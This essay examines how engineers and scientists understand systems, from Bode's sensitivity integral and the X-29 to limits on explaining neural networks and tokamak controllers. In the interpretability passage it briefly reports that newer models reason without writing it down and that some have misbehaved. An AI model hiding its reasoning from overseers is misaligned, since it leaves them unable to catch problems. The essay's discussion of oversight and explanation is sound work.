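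Schrödinger was right that waves would be easier to work with, and most physicists adopted them for everyday calculation. But his picture was less literal than he had hoped. The wave for two electrons exists in a space of six dimensions, and Born showed that physicists could interpret the wave as a source of probabilities instead of a vibrating substance. In 1927 Heisenberg wrote that physicists understand a theory when they can see its qualitative experimental consequences in simple cases and know that it doesn't contradict itself. This standard is very close to de Regt and Dieks's criterion, and it doesn't require a picture.

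A picture is not always enough, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explanation in Mathematics* gives the example of a tennis racket. If you hold the racket flat by its handle, toss it so that the head flips end over end, and catch the handle after one turn, the racket will almost always have made a half twist as well, so that the other face is up. Everything about the racket is visible, but few people would predict the twist. Ashbaugh, Chicone and Cushman explained it in 1991 by analysing the differential equations of the motion. An explanation can also work without a picture. Nobody can draw the distillation column's ellipse for a plant with a dozen actuators, but an engineer can still read a ranked list of twelve singular values and see which combinations will be difficult.

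De Regt later went further in *Scientific understanding* (2015), which identifies understanding with the ability to use a theory to predict what a system will do, and argues that this requires an intelligible theory but not a true one. Scientists do learn a lot from idealised models, but the idea is riskier in a plant. An operator who thinks of the paper machine as two separate loops has an intelligible theory that predicts well for months, until the steam in section 5 reaches its limit. A scientist can revise a simple model when it fails, but an operator may discover the failure during an emergency.

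### Explanation by constraint

No way of distributing 23 whole strawberries among three friends gives them equal shares, because 23 is not divisible by 3. Lange (2013), in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, uses cases like this to argue that some explanations of physical facts are not causal. These explanations cite facts that are "modally stronger" than causal laws, meaning they would hold even if the laws of nature were different.

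A small change to the distillation example gives a similar case. If all four coefficients were 1, y₁ and y₂ would both equal u₁ + u₂, and no settings could make them differ. An engineer who had tried a hundred controllers on this column could stop looking, because the limit comes from the column itself and would hold for any controller.

Craver and Povich object in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations* that Lange's account also admits explanations that run backwards. If the three friends did end up with equal shares of whole strawberries, the same arithmetic implies that they didn't start with 23, but the equal shares don't explain why they didn't. The arithmetic is equally necessary in both directions, so something besides necessity must make only one direction explanatory. Povich reports Lange's reply in *Modality and constitution in distinctively mathematical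 explanations*: the facts in a proper explanation are either modally stronger than causal laws or part of what people understand the task or arrangement to be. The numbers of strawberries and friends are part of the sharing task, but the outcome isn't.

The objection seems right at least for machines, where the direction usually comes from what people built first. But it has little effect on the practical use of constraints. To understand why no controller meets a specification, an engineer needs a fact that holds for all controllers, and the most useful one in control theory dates from the 1940s.

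### Bode's integral

Feedback doesn't reduce all disturbances equally. For a disturbance that rises and falls at frequency ω, let |S(jω)| be the size of its effect with feedback divided by its size without. A value of 0.2 means that feedback cuts the effect to a fifth, and a value of 2 means that feedback doubles it. Engineers call S the sensitivity function. It equals 1/(1 + L), where L describes how a signal changes in size and timing as it travels once around the loop. The electrical engineer Hendrik Bode found a rule for stable systems that others later extended to unstable ones:

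∫₀^∞ ln |S(jω)| dω = π Σ Re(pₖ)

The pₖ are the loop's unstable poles. Each corresponds to a motion that would grow without limit if nothing corrected it, and the pole's real part is the rate of growth. The logarithm is negative where feedback helps and positive where it does harm. If there are no unstable poles, the right-hand side is zero, so the negative and positive areas must cancel.

Suppose a stable loop halves every disturbance slower than 1 radian per second (about one cycle in six seconds), and its hardware has no effect above 3 radians per second. The helpful area is ln 2. The loop must spread an equal harmful area over the remaining 2 radians per second, so somewhere in that range it amplifies disturbances by a factor of at least √2, or about 1.4. If the designer cuts the slow disturbances to a tenth instead, this minimum rises to about 3.2. Engineers call this the waterbed effect,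 because pushing a waterbed down in one place raises it in another. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019) explains that when the loop has unstable poles, the harmful area must exceed the helpful one.

We can explain what happens at any single frequency causally. A correction that arrives half a cycle late pushes in the same direction as the disturbance and makes it worse. But this doesn't explain why the two areas balance exactly for every possible controller. That result follows from a short argument in complex analysis.

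According to *Lecture 16*, from an MIT course on control (Frazzoli, 2011), the formula holds for a linear system with one loop if the closed loop is stable and L shrinks faster than 1/ω at high frequencies. If L shrinks only as fast as 1/ω, the right-hand side gains a negative term, −κπ/2, where κ measures the loop's strength at high frequency, so feedback can achieve some net improvement. Physical hardware doesn't usually permit this. For plants with several loops, a similar rule covers all directions together, so a designer can shift the harm between directions as well as between frequencies.

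The integral covers only feedback, so a controller that also uses forecasts of disturbances, as the greenhouse controller does with the weather, can partly avoid the trade-off. The integral also assumes a linear controller, and a neural network is not linear. But near a steady operating point, a smooth network responds to small disturbances almost as a linear controller would, so training cannot remove the trade-off there.

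### Stein and the X-29

*Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003), the published version of a 1989 lecture, treats Bode's rule as a conservation law. Stein calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares the control designer to someone digging a ditch, who can only move dirt from one place to another. Every plant has an "available bandwidth", a frequency above which nobody can count on the model, and the designer must put all the dirt below it. Stein rejects the common suggestion of spreading the dirt very thinly over infinitely many high frequencies, because this would require the loop to behave very precisely at those frequencies, and real hardware does not.

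He applies this to balancing a broomstick on one's hand. A stick of length ℓ falls away from vertical at a rate p = √(g/ℓ), where g is the acceleration of gravity, so shorter sticks fall faster. If the balancer keeps the sensitivity constant across the available bandwidth Ω, the lowest possible sensitivity is e^(πp/Ω). Stein puts human bandwidth at 10 to 15 radians per second. At 12, the formula gives about 2.3 for a stick one metre long, 4.4 for a stick of one foot and 13 for one of ten centimetres. At such high sensitivities, tiny errors can topple the stick. This is a very good explanation by de Regt and Dieks's criterion, because someone who has seen it can tell without calculating that faster reactions would allow shorter sticks and that practising a cleverer technique would not help much.

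The X-29 was an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its designers made it slightly unstable at supersonic speeds for the sake of performance, which left it violently unstable at lower speeds, with a pole of 6 radians per second. Flying it by hand would have been like balancing a one-foot stick. The bending of the fuselage and the sampling rate of the computers limited the available bandwidth to about 40 radians per second. The designers also wanted good performance up to 3 radians per second, and adding up the areas gives a lowest possible peak sensitivity of

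e^((6π + 3)/40) ≈ 1.7

Stein's chart shows about 1.75. Phase margin measures how much extra lag a loop can take before it becomes unstable. Military rules required a margin of 45 degrees, but Stein's idealised design could reach at most 35. Several teams had tried and failed to find an acceptable controller. The aircraft flew because the authorities relaxed the specification, and measurements in flight closely matched the idealised design.

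The X-29 also illustrates Craver and Povich's objection. An engineer could use the same formula to calculate the aircraft's instability from its measured sensitivity, but the sensitivity doesn't explain the instability. The shape of the airframe made the aircraft unstable before anyone designed a controller, and the integral does not contain that causal fact. Bode's rule explains why no controller could do better, *given* the airframe and the hardware.

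Stein mainly criticizes other mathematics. The teams had used automated design methods, in which an engineer sets weights and a program computes the best controller, and these methods kept them from seeing the limit until late in the project. He also quotes a theorem, well known to specialists, that the sensitivity of a stable loop must equal 0 or 1 at certain points in the complex plane. The theorem applies to the X-29 too, but a reader can know it without noticing that it describes dangerous machines. Stein warns colleagues against hiding "under a cloak of mathematics". His remedy is also mathematical, but in a form that lets engineers see what will happen to the aircraft.

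### Leaving out the details

Explanations can also work by showing that most of the details don't matter, as the philosopher Robert Batterman argued in *The Devil in the Details* (2002). Chemically different fluids follow the same law close to the temperature and pressure at which the difference between liquid and gas disappears. A full account of the molecules in one fluid would not explain why another behaves the same way. Physicists explain the shared behavior with a mathematical procedure that removes the small-scale details step by step and shows that the law doesn't depend on them.

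Feedback offers a humbler example, and the sensitivity function measures it. Let P be the plant's response to the controller's commands and T the response of the whole loop to a change in setpoint. For a small change in the plant,

(change in T)/T = S × (change in P)/P

At frequencies where the sensitivity S is 0.1, a 10% error in an engineer's model of the plant changes the predicted response of the loop by only about 1%. The engineer can therefore know little about the heat exchanger and still explain why the tank follows slow setpoint changes, and why knowing so little is harmless. At frequencies where S is above 1, the details of the plant matter more with feedback than without it. By Bode's rule, every stable loop that meets his conditions and suppresses some disturbances has such frequencies.

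Every explanation leaves things out. In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, Demichelis (2024) concludes that a model that explains an algorithm must contain less information than the algorithm, and recalls Borges's story about a map as large as the empire it depicted, which later generations found useless. Batterman's explanations also show that the missing information makes no difference, which is harder than leaving it out. In the distillation example, a 10% error in one actuator made little difference when both readings rose together but ruined the result when they moved apart. An explanation that omitted the error would be fine for the first request and badly misleading for the second.

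### Proofs that nobody has taken in

A computer may prove that a controlled plant has some property, using a proof that no person can follow. Mathematicians first faced this situation in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced this four-colour theorem to well over a thousand cases, far too many to check by hand, and had a computer check them.

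In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians mean by "proof". Earlier proofs had been surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could go through the whole argument and see that it worked. Nobody had surveyed this one, so belief in the theorem rested partly on evidence that a computer had run correctly, much as belief in a physical result rests on an experiment. Georges Gonthier later had a proof-checking program verify the entire argument, which removed most of the reason to worry about mistakes but didn't make the proof easier to survey.

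Mathematicians often accept proofs they have not surveyed themselves. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow admits that he gave up on fully understanding several major theorems in his field and trusts the people who have read the proofs. A person can also survey a proof without understanding it. As a student in 1985, Fortnow spent many hours on a manuscript by Johan Håstad until he had checked every step, but when his adviser, Michael Sipser, asked him for the intuition behind the proof, he had none. He understood the result only years later, after he and a colleague had written a different proof.

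The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 was unusual because certainty came before understanding. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, where c is some fixed positive number. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved this false. The new algorithm's exponent grows like n log log n/√(log n), which is eventually smaller than cn for any positive c. Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the announcement came with a proof of a slightly weaker bound in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards.

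By 28 October two computer scientists, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, had posted simpler proofs, accepting a weaker bound to make the argument clearer. Fortnow had not checked the original proof but considered the hypothesis refuted, and he told readers who wanted to understand the argument to start with O'Donnell's version. A month later, Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, described an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who say that the main ideas are their own and that ChatGPT helped extensively in exploring them. People kept working for weeks after the computer check had settled that the result was true, because they wanted to understand why.

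The same thing happens to individual specialists. In 2016, Henry Yuen proved a partial result about a problem in quantum computing, and an OpenAI model later proved the full result. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that the proof is correct, partly because a Lean version reportedly exists, and says he'll need time to digest it. But he can already see that it starts where his own paper stopped and gets around the limits of his method. This initial understanding depends on his years of work on the problem.

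After a machine check, people still have to decide whether the computer proved the right thing. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) points out that someone may translate a theorem into Lean incorrectly, so that Lean verifies a different theorem. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked the Lean statement of the new result and found that it correctly expresses the result for the weaker bound. He also calculated that the version of the algorithm with the best bound tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The theorem is true, but it makes no difference to how long any actual 3-SAT problem takes to solve.

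Control engineers should be familiar with correct proofs that leave out something they need to know. The proof that a PI controller removes leftover error, for example, doesn't show how long that takes. Proofs that use a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that engineers show always falls in order to prove stability, call for the same caution. Someone has to read what was proved and judge whether it covers the conditions the plant will meet.

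Understanding why a result holds is also different from understanding what follows from it. Hundreds of published results, perhaps thousands, had assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows how to recover many of them in a weaker form by assuming an older hypothesis, from 1990, which the new algorithms do not affect. Someone could do useful work of this kind without understanding why the refutation holds.

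### Knowing the limits of a controller nobody can read

Singular values describe the plant, and Bode's integral applies to every stabilising controller that meets its conditions. Engineers can therefore use both to understand what the machine can and cannot do, even after somebody replaces the controller. Suppose the owners of the distillation column install a neural network that nobody can interpret. Their engineers still know that making both products purer will take large, opposite moves, and that a small valve error could spoil the result. If the supplier promises that the network's feedback suppresses small disturbances at every frequency, the engineers can reject the claim without examining the network's weights.

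This kind of explanation doesn't extend to particular events. If the network cuts the boiling at ten past three, engineers can't explain why from the singular values or the integral, because many different controllers satisfy the same constraints and would have acted differently. Woodward's approach helps somewhat. Engineers can give the network slightly different readings in a simulation and record how its command changes. This gives a true causal answer to each question they think to ask, but perhaps no pattern that would let them predict its next command. The operator also has to connect facts about combinations and frequencies with the valves and alarms in the control room. Designers have tried to help with displays of a plant's abstract functions.

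The equations may also stop describing the plant. An unstable aircraft with limited actuators can recover only from disturbances below a certain size, however good its controller. Stein simulated the X-29 with limits on how fast its control surfaces could move, and found that a command only slightly larger than one it had followed safely sent it out of control. Contemporary press reports blamed similar limits for the crash of a prototype Saab Gripen fighter in February 1989, and indicated that the control hardware had not malfunctioned. A linear analysis of the Gripen could have been correct and still have given its pilot no warning that the aircraft was about to leave the conditions the analysis assumed.

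## When no short and faithful explanation exists

An engineer can feed a neural network slightly different readings, write down each response, and soon have a long list of true statements about it. Most people would expect an explanation to be much shorter. Since 2025, several researchers have tried to prove that nothing much shorter can be completely accurate for capable AI systems. Their proofs use a measure of length that mathematicians developed in the 1960s.

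### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string or a function is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, give the example of the digits 01 repeated a million times. The string fills hundreds of pages, but one line of code can print it. The results of two million coin tosses fill just as many pages, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the list can print them, because there are far fewer short programs than possible lists. Fewer than 2^(n−10) programs are shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of n bits can be shortened by more than ten bits.

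The program has to give the same command as the controller for every possible set of readings. For a PI controller, this takes a line of code and a few numbers. A model predictive controller (MPC) whose table has thousands of regions may also have low complexity, because a fairly short program can state the model, the cost function and the limits, and then search for the best moves.

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Finding a short program proves that the complexity is no greater than that program's length, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. For any fixed set of axioms, there is also a length beyond which nobody can prove from those axioms that a particular object has no shorter program. So a supplier who claims that a complicated controller has no simple explanation probably can't prove it using Kolmogorov complexity.

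### What a simpler explanation gets wrong

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation of a system f as another function, g, that approximates f and is simple enough for people to interpret. "Simple enough" means that g's Kolmogorov complexity, K(g), is below some threshold. His complexity gap theorem is:

if K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x

Here c is a constant that doesn't depend on the system. The proof is that if g agreed with f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so f could not be more complex than g.

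This follows almost directly from the definition, and it doesn't establish much. The explanation has to be wrong about at least one input, but the plant may never encounter that input, and the error may be small. Rao's lower limit on the worst error is the smallest possible difference between two outputs, so for a valve that moves in steps of 0.1%, the theorem guarantees only that the explanation is off by at least 0.1% on some input.

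Rao has a stronger result for functions with no pattern. Suppose a system has n on-off inputs and one on-off output, and a coin toss decides each of the 2^n entries in its table. Then almost certainly every short explanation is wrong about at least a quarter of the entries. Rao states this for explanations nearly as long as the table, but the arithmetic in his proof supports it only up to about 18% of that length. In any case, nobody would run a plant with a controller whose outputs were chosen at random.

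Smooth functions are closer to real controllers. Rao considers functions whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the inputs. Such a function can be explained by dividing the range of each input into levels, which cuts the space of inputs into boxes, and tabulating the output at the centre of each box. The tabulated value will be nearly right throughout the box. With ten levels per input, the table has ten entries for one input, a hundred for two and ten million for seven. Reading the seven-input table at one entry per second, without stopping, would take almost four months. The controller at the Burnaby refinery has 108 variables, so its table would have 10^108 entries.

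Rao's argument does not establish his conclusion that the length of an explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The table only proves that exponentially many entries are enough, not that they are necessary. For example, a weighted sum of seven inputs fills a table of ten million entries, but eight numbers describe it completely. Rao also gives a lower limit that he takes to confirm the exponential growth, but when rearranged, it only requires the length to grow roughly in proportion to the number of inputs.

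A counting argument shows that some smooth functions are exponentially hard to explain. If we divide the domain of a flat function into ten million boxes and put a small bump in each, pointing either up or down, we can make 2^10,000,000 different functions. An explanation accurate to within less than the height of a bump can fit only one of these functions. There are too few short programs to explain them all, so most need an explanation of about ten million bits. Other smooth functions, such as weighted sums, are easy to explain, and engineers have to examine a given controller to find out which kind it resembles.

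Under Rao's regulatory impossibility theorem, no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error in those explanations. A regulator would have to limit how complex the systems may be, tolerate some error, or accept that people will not understand the systems. Rao recommends that rules specify both how simple an explanation must be and how much error it may contain, with less error allowed where the risk is higher.

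That is sensible advice, since a demand for "full explainability" with no stated tolerance is hard to meet or enforce. The theorem is less well supported. Its proof requires the error of a simple explanation to become significant as systems grow more complex, but the only lower limit it puts on that error is again the smallest difference between two outputs. A more complicated controller does not make the valve's steps any bigger, so the proof does not rule out an enormously complex controller with a simple explanation that is never off by more than 0.1%.

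### Performance, faithfulness and length

Suzuki and Wang bring in how well the system performs. An AI that always gave the same answer would be easy to explain, but it would be useless in a complicated environment. They prove that

E[−log Q(Y|X)] + E[ℓ(X) + 2 log(ℓ(X) + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] + c

X is an input and Y is the right output. E is the average over the inputs and outputs that occur in the environment. Q(Y|X) is the probability that the system gives to Y. The average of −log Q(Y|X), the expected log perplexity, is small when the system performs well. ℓ(X) is the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of what the system does with X, meaning one from which a fixed program can calculate the probability of every output to any desired precision. C(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that produces Y when given X, so its average measures how complex the environment is. The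 constant c doesn't depend on the system.

The inequality holds because an explanation can be turned into a program. Given a faithful explanation, a computer can calculate the probability that the system produces each output. It can then assign shorter code words to likelier outputs, so that about −log Q(Y|X) bits are enough to identify Y. The explanation and the code word together produce Y from X, so they can't be shorter than the shortest program that does so. The term with the factor of 2 accounts for the extra bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

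When a system performs well in a complex environment, an explanation of it therefore cannot be both interpretable to people and completely faithful. Suzuki and Wang use shortness as a stand-in for interpretability, because nobody can interpret a text too long to read. A person reading nonstop at a normal speed would get through about four billion bits in a year. A language model with a billion weights, small by the standards of 2026, takes up 16 billion bits. Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should usually give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use.

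This bound is much less restrictive for a controller than for a chatbot. A program can always produce Y by containing it, so C(Y|X) is never much greater than the length of Y. If a controller sets eight valves and each command takes 16 bits, Y is 128 bits long. The bound therefore can't require the explanation of any one decision to be much longer than 128 bits, or about 18 characters of plain text. The bound also applies to an explanation of the whole controller, but doesn't require that explanation to be any longer.

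Y could instead be a whole day of good commands, given a day of readings, which would make it very long. But if a short rule controls the plant well, a short program can calculate the commands, and C(Y|X) is small again. Suzuki and Wang accept that the conflict disappears when a short program can do the task. They doubt that one exists for language, since nobody generated good text before large models, and they call this a hypothesis. In contrast, short rules such as PI control have run most of industry for decades. A plant that only a neural network can control well would be better evidence of a conflict, though even there someone might later find a short rule.

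### Short descriptions that explain nothing

A control network with 50,000 weights of 16 bits each contains 800,000 bits. At Suzuki and Wang's reading speed, a person could read every weight in less than two hours but would probably learn nothing about why the network had closed a valve.

The network may have an even shorter description. If engineers trained it entirely in a simulator and the run is repeatable, then the simulator code, the training code and the number that started the random choices are enough to reproduce every weight. This description is completely faithful by Suzuki and Wang's definition, and for a large network it could be far shorter than the list of weights, but an operator who asked about the valve would not accept it as an answer.

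Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a similar point about zip files. A zip file contains the same information as the original in fewer bits, but it doesn't help anyone understand the original. They hold that explanations are compressions that help people understand. Suzuki and Wang agree that shortness is necessary for interpretability but not sufficient. So the theorems can show at most that some explanations are impossible. They don't guarantee that a short, faithful explanation, where one exists, will be useful, a problem operators have had with MPC for decades.

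### Searching for common ground

Even a good explanation has to start from something the listener knows. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, model explaining as a search for such a starting point. The explainer knows N_R concepts, of which the listener shares N_K. At each step the explainer picks a concept and finds out whether the listener knows it. If so, the explainer can build a path from it to the thing that needs explaining, and the listener accepts the path however long it is. The expected number of steps is

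N_R / (N_K + 1)

With 1,000 concepts and nine in common, the search takes 100 steps on average. With 99 in common, it takes ten. If the two people have time for only 20 steps, they fail about 83% of the time with nine concepts in common and 12% with 99. The search takes longer if the explainer knows more but the overlap stays the same. An expert with 10,000 concepts and nine in common would need 1,000 steps on average.

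Giving up can also be rational while there is still common ground to find. Suppose the two start out considering every possible amount of overlap between their concepts equally likely. The first concept then has an even chance of working. After one failure, the chance for the next is about a third, and after nine failures it is one in eleven. If the effort of each attempt equals a tenth of the value of a successful explanation, they should stop there, even though they may share dozens of concepts they haven't tried.

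Truong and colleagues conclude that people may permanently need to trust complex AI systems instead of understanding them, and that this trust should come from a record of reliability in a particular field. They also warn that language models can produce convincing but false explanations, which could lead people to stop asking for real ones.

The model assumes that everyone is honest, motivated and communicates perfectly, and that every concept connects directly to every other. Truong and colleagues regard this as the best case for explanation, since real knowledge has fewer connections and is harder to search. But their explainer chooses concepts blindly, which is far from the best case. An engineer who has worked with operators would start with the valve that had reached its limit, and operators can say what they already know. Fewer connections might even help, if they pointed the explainer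 towards the relevant concepts. The formula fairly describes a stranger explaining something to a stranger, but there is no obvious reason why software designed for a particular control room should have to start with no knowledge of its operators.

### How many variables a person can consider together

Rao's theorems assume some limit on the complexity that people can handle, but he doesn't measure it. In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) measured something related. They showed bar charts of invented data on everyday topics to 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who were used to reading such data. Each participant had to complete a written description so that it matched the chart.

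In a two-way interaction, the effect of one variable depends on another. People might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and prefer them more strongly for carrot cake than for chocolate. A three-way interaction adds a variable that changes how much the type of cake matters, and the problems went up to five-way interactions. Each variable had only two values. Halford and colleagues also kept the amount of text and the number of bars as equal as they could when comparing levels, for instance by setting two three-way problems against one four-way problem. This made it less likely that people failed at the harder problems because there was more to read.

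Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions. Halford and colleagues suggest that four variables is about the limit. In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford recalls participants saying of the four-way problems, "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". He warns that overloaded workers may switch to a simplified version of the task that doesn't take everything into account. He says the danger is greatest under time pressure or when circumstances combine in unusual ways. Both conditions are common when something goes wrong in a plant.

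The limit applies to variables that a person has to consider *together*. A controller that adds up the separate effects of 20 readings involves no interactions, so an operator can go through them one at a time. Even a five-way interaction can be easy if people can break it into steps. For example, under the rule "close the valve if an odd number of these five alarms are on", the effect of each alarm depends on all the others, but people can follow the rule by counting. Halford and colleagues chose problems that made such shortcuts difficult.

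People can also combine several variables into one. According to *The Magical Mystery Four*, a review of research on working memory, young adults can hold three to five meaningful items in mind, and what counts as one item depends on what a person has learned. An engineer who thinks of a distillation column as responding strongly in one direction and weakly in another keeps track of two things instead of the four coefficients a beginner sees.

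Designers have nevertheless turned the finding into a rule. *An alternative to the black box* describes software that learns readable strategies for scheduling jobs, using decision trees with at most three variables beyond the one at the root. The limit is cautious, but the experiment doesn't quite support it. Someone reading a decision tree can answer one question at a time along a branch, and may never need to consider all the variables at once. A tree with six levels could be easier to follow than a formula in which four quantities interact.

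### How real plants differ from the worst case

The table needs ten million entries only if the plant can reach ten million distinct boxes, and most plants can't. In a distillation column, the temperatures at neighbouring levels rise and fall together, so seven thermometers may in effect measure only two independent quantities. Rao proves that when a system's inputs stay on a surface with fewer dimensions than there are inputs, the size of the table depends on the smaller number. In his example, a system with 1,000 inputs that lie close to a ten-dimensional surface needs a table for ten dimensions. With two independent quantities, the column's table would need a hundred entries instead of ten million.

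However, Rao's result concerns only the average error over the inputs that usually occur. A broken thermometer or a blocked pipe can move the readings off the usual surface, to places where the hundred entries contain no information, so the explanation may fail at the same time as the plant.

Explanations of a small region are simpler still. If the output barely changes near the present readings, a single number describes what the controller does there. Rao argues that the length of a local explanation grows with the logarithm of the region's size. The claim is safe for small regions, but he doesn't count the bits needed to store a different output for each part of a larger one. The paper machine example has a simple local rule, in which the extra steam in section 4 equals the excess moisture at the size press. The rule stops working when section 5 reaches its limit, so an operator also needs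 to know where the region ends.

Few people need a completely faithful explanation. The operator of the paper machine wants to know why the steam in section 4 went up, and doesn't care about the third decimal place. But how much error is acceptable depends on when it occurs. If a controller acts once a second, an explanation that is right 99.9% of the time is wrong about 86 times a day. The percentage doesn't show whether those errors are tiny and scattered over ordinary operation, which would hardly matter, or all occur during one upset lasting a minute and a half, which would matter a great deal.

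### Concepts that people may be unable to learn

The theorems leave open whether people could learn to understand what a trained network does, given enough time and good teaching. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture, in their Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms a neural network learns if the network generalises, meaning that it handles cases it was not trained on.

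They reason that a network can do well on new cases only if it has picked up regularities in the old ones, and that a regularity allows a shorter description. Networks trained on random data can memorise it but have nothing to generalise from, so Rao's coin-toss functions, the clearest examples of something nobody could explain, fall outside the conjecture. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the principle necessary for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain neural networks through the causes at work inside them. This gives researchers in the field a reason to hope the principle is true, but it isn't evidence that it is.

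The opposite view is that some networks use alien concepts, real and useful regularities that no human could grasp. A remark Halford made about his experiment supports this view. He said in the University of Queensland article that people can conceive of at most four dimensions, and that a world with five would therefore be beyond human understanding.

Taken literally, that is hard to believe. Physicists routinely work with the six-dimensional wave for two electrons, and they can often tell what it will do without a full calculation. They rely on notation and years of practice, which the participants in Halford's experiment did not have for their bar charts. Evidence from mathematics is also encouraging. When an AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, people wrote simpler proofs within days. But a proof has to use definitions that mathematicians already share, and a network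 trained to control a plasma does not have to.

Some regularities may lie between coin tosses and physics, with descriptions much shorter than a list of cases but still too long or too interconnected for a person to learn. Nobody has shown that trained networks contain any, and doing so would be difficult because a person who fails to learn a concept today might succeed with a better teacher. The conjecture is equally hard to confirm, since learning a hundred concepts is little evidence that a person can learn the next one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves hold that the best explanation depends on what the listener already knows and wants to do, which makes "human-understandable" a loose standard. A concept that a specialist could learn in five years would satisfy the conjecture but wouldn't help an operator on a night shift.

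Two of the main groups trying to explain neural networks have scaled back their ambitions. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve more directly. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). That team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now prioritizes work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

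A complete account had proved difficult, but Lindsey's reasons for postponing one are largely about urgency. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only their outputs may miss problems, and Anthropic needs to investigate cases in which its models have already misbehaved. These reasons don't show that a full explanation is impossible. The networks are also language models, often with many billions of weights. A complete account would be much easier to attempt for a controller with a few thousand weights and a handful of readings, and its engineers could check the result against a plant whose physics they already know.

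## Neural networks that run fusion machines, cooling systems and chemical plants

Neural networks that control real machines can be very small. One that ran the magnets of a Swiss fusion machine in 2022 had 266,280 adjustable numbers, and a later one in San Diego had about 38,000. Both controlled systems that physicists describe well with equations, so these networks are good cases for finding out how much people can know about a learned controller without following each of its commands.

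### A plasma that nobody can see or steer by hand

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy. The fuel has to be hotter than 100 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms. In a tokamak, magnetic fields hold this plasma away from the walls of a ring-shaped vessel. Coils around the vessel produce part of the field, and an electric current through the plasma produces the rest.

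Operators cannot simply measure the plasma's shape. Wire loops and probes record the magnetic field outside the plasma, and a program works backwards to a plasma that would produce those readings. It assumes that forces balance at every point:

J × B = ∇p

J is the density of the electric current, B the magnetic field and p the pressure, so the magnetic force on the current exactly balances the outward push of the hot gas. For a plasma that is the same all the way round the ring, this becomes the Grad–Shafranov equation, and the program looks for the solution that best fits the sensor readings. Even a finding as simple as "the plasma is two centimetres too high" is calculated from these equations.

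A person cannot steer the plasma by hand because it moves too fast. Physicists like to stretch it vertically because a taller plasma holds its heat better, but a stretched plasma is unstable, so any small vertical movement grows. In the Swiss experiments, the growth rate was about 150 per second for a mildly stretched plasma and over 1,400 per second for a very tall one. Without control, a displacement of one millimetre would grow to ten centimetres in about 31 milliseconds in the mildly stretched plasma and about 3 milliseconds in the very tall one. A person needs roughly 200 milliseconds to react. Stein's formula for the broomstick also rules out manual control. With a human bandwidth of 12 radians per second and a growth rate of 150 per second, the lowest possible sensitivity is about 10^17, compared with 4.4 for the one-foot stick.

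Losing control of the plasma can cause a disruption, a sudden collapse that puts large loads on the machine. On EXL-50U, a tokamak run by the Chinese company ENN, 95 of 251 recent discharges (single runs of a tokamak, also called shots) disrupted, and uncontrolled vertical movement of the plasma was the main cause. A few disruptions could irreversibly damage ITER, the much larger international tokamak under construction in France.

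So nobody proposes giving this job back to people. Fusion laboratories choose between automatic controllers that engineers wrote and automatic controllers that engineers trained.

### The TCV controller of 2022

The first network to control a whole plasma shape on a real tokamak ran on TCV, at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes the method the network replaced. Engineers calculate coil currents in advance for each new shape, add separate PID loops for the plasma's height, radial position and current, and usually add an outer loop to correct the shape. The loops must not interfere with each other. This method generally works, but engineers have to redo much of it whenever physicists want a different shape.

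The new controller was a single network that received readings from 34 loops and 38 probes, the currents in 19 coils, and the targets. It sent a voltage command to each coil 10,000 times a second. Only half of each 100-microsecond cycle was free for calculation, which is one reason the network was small.

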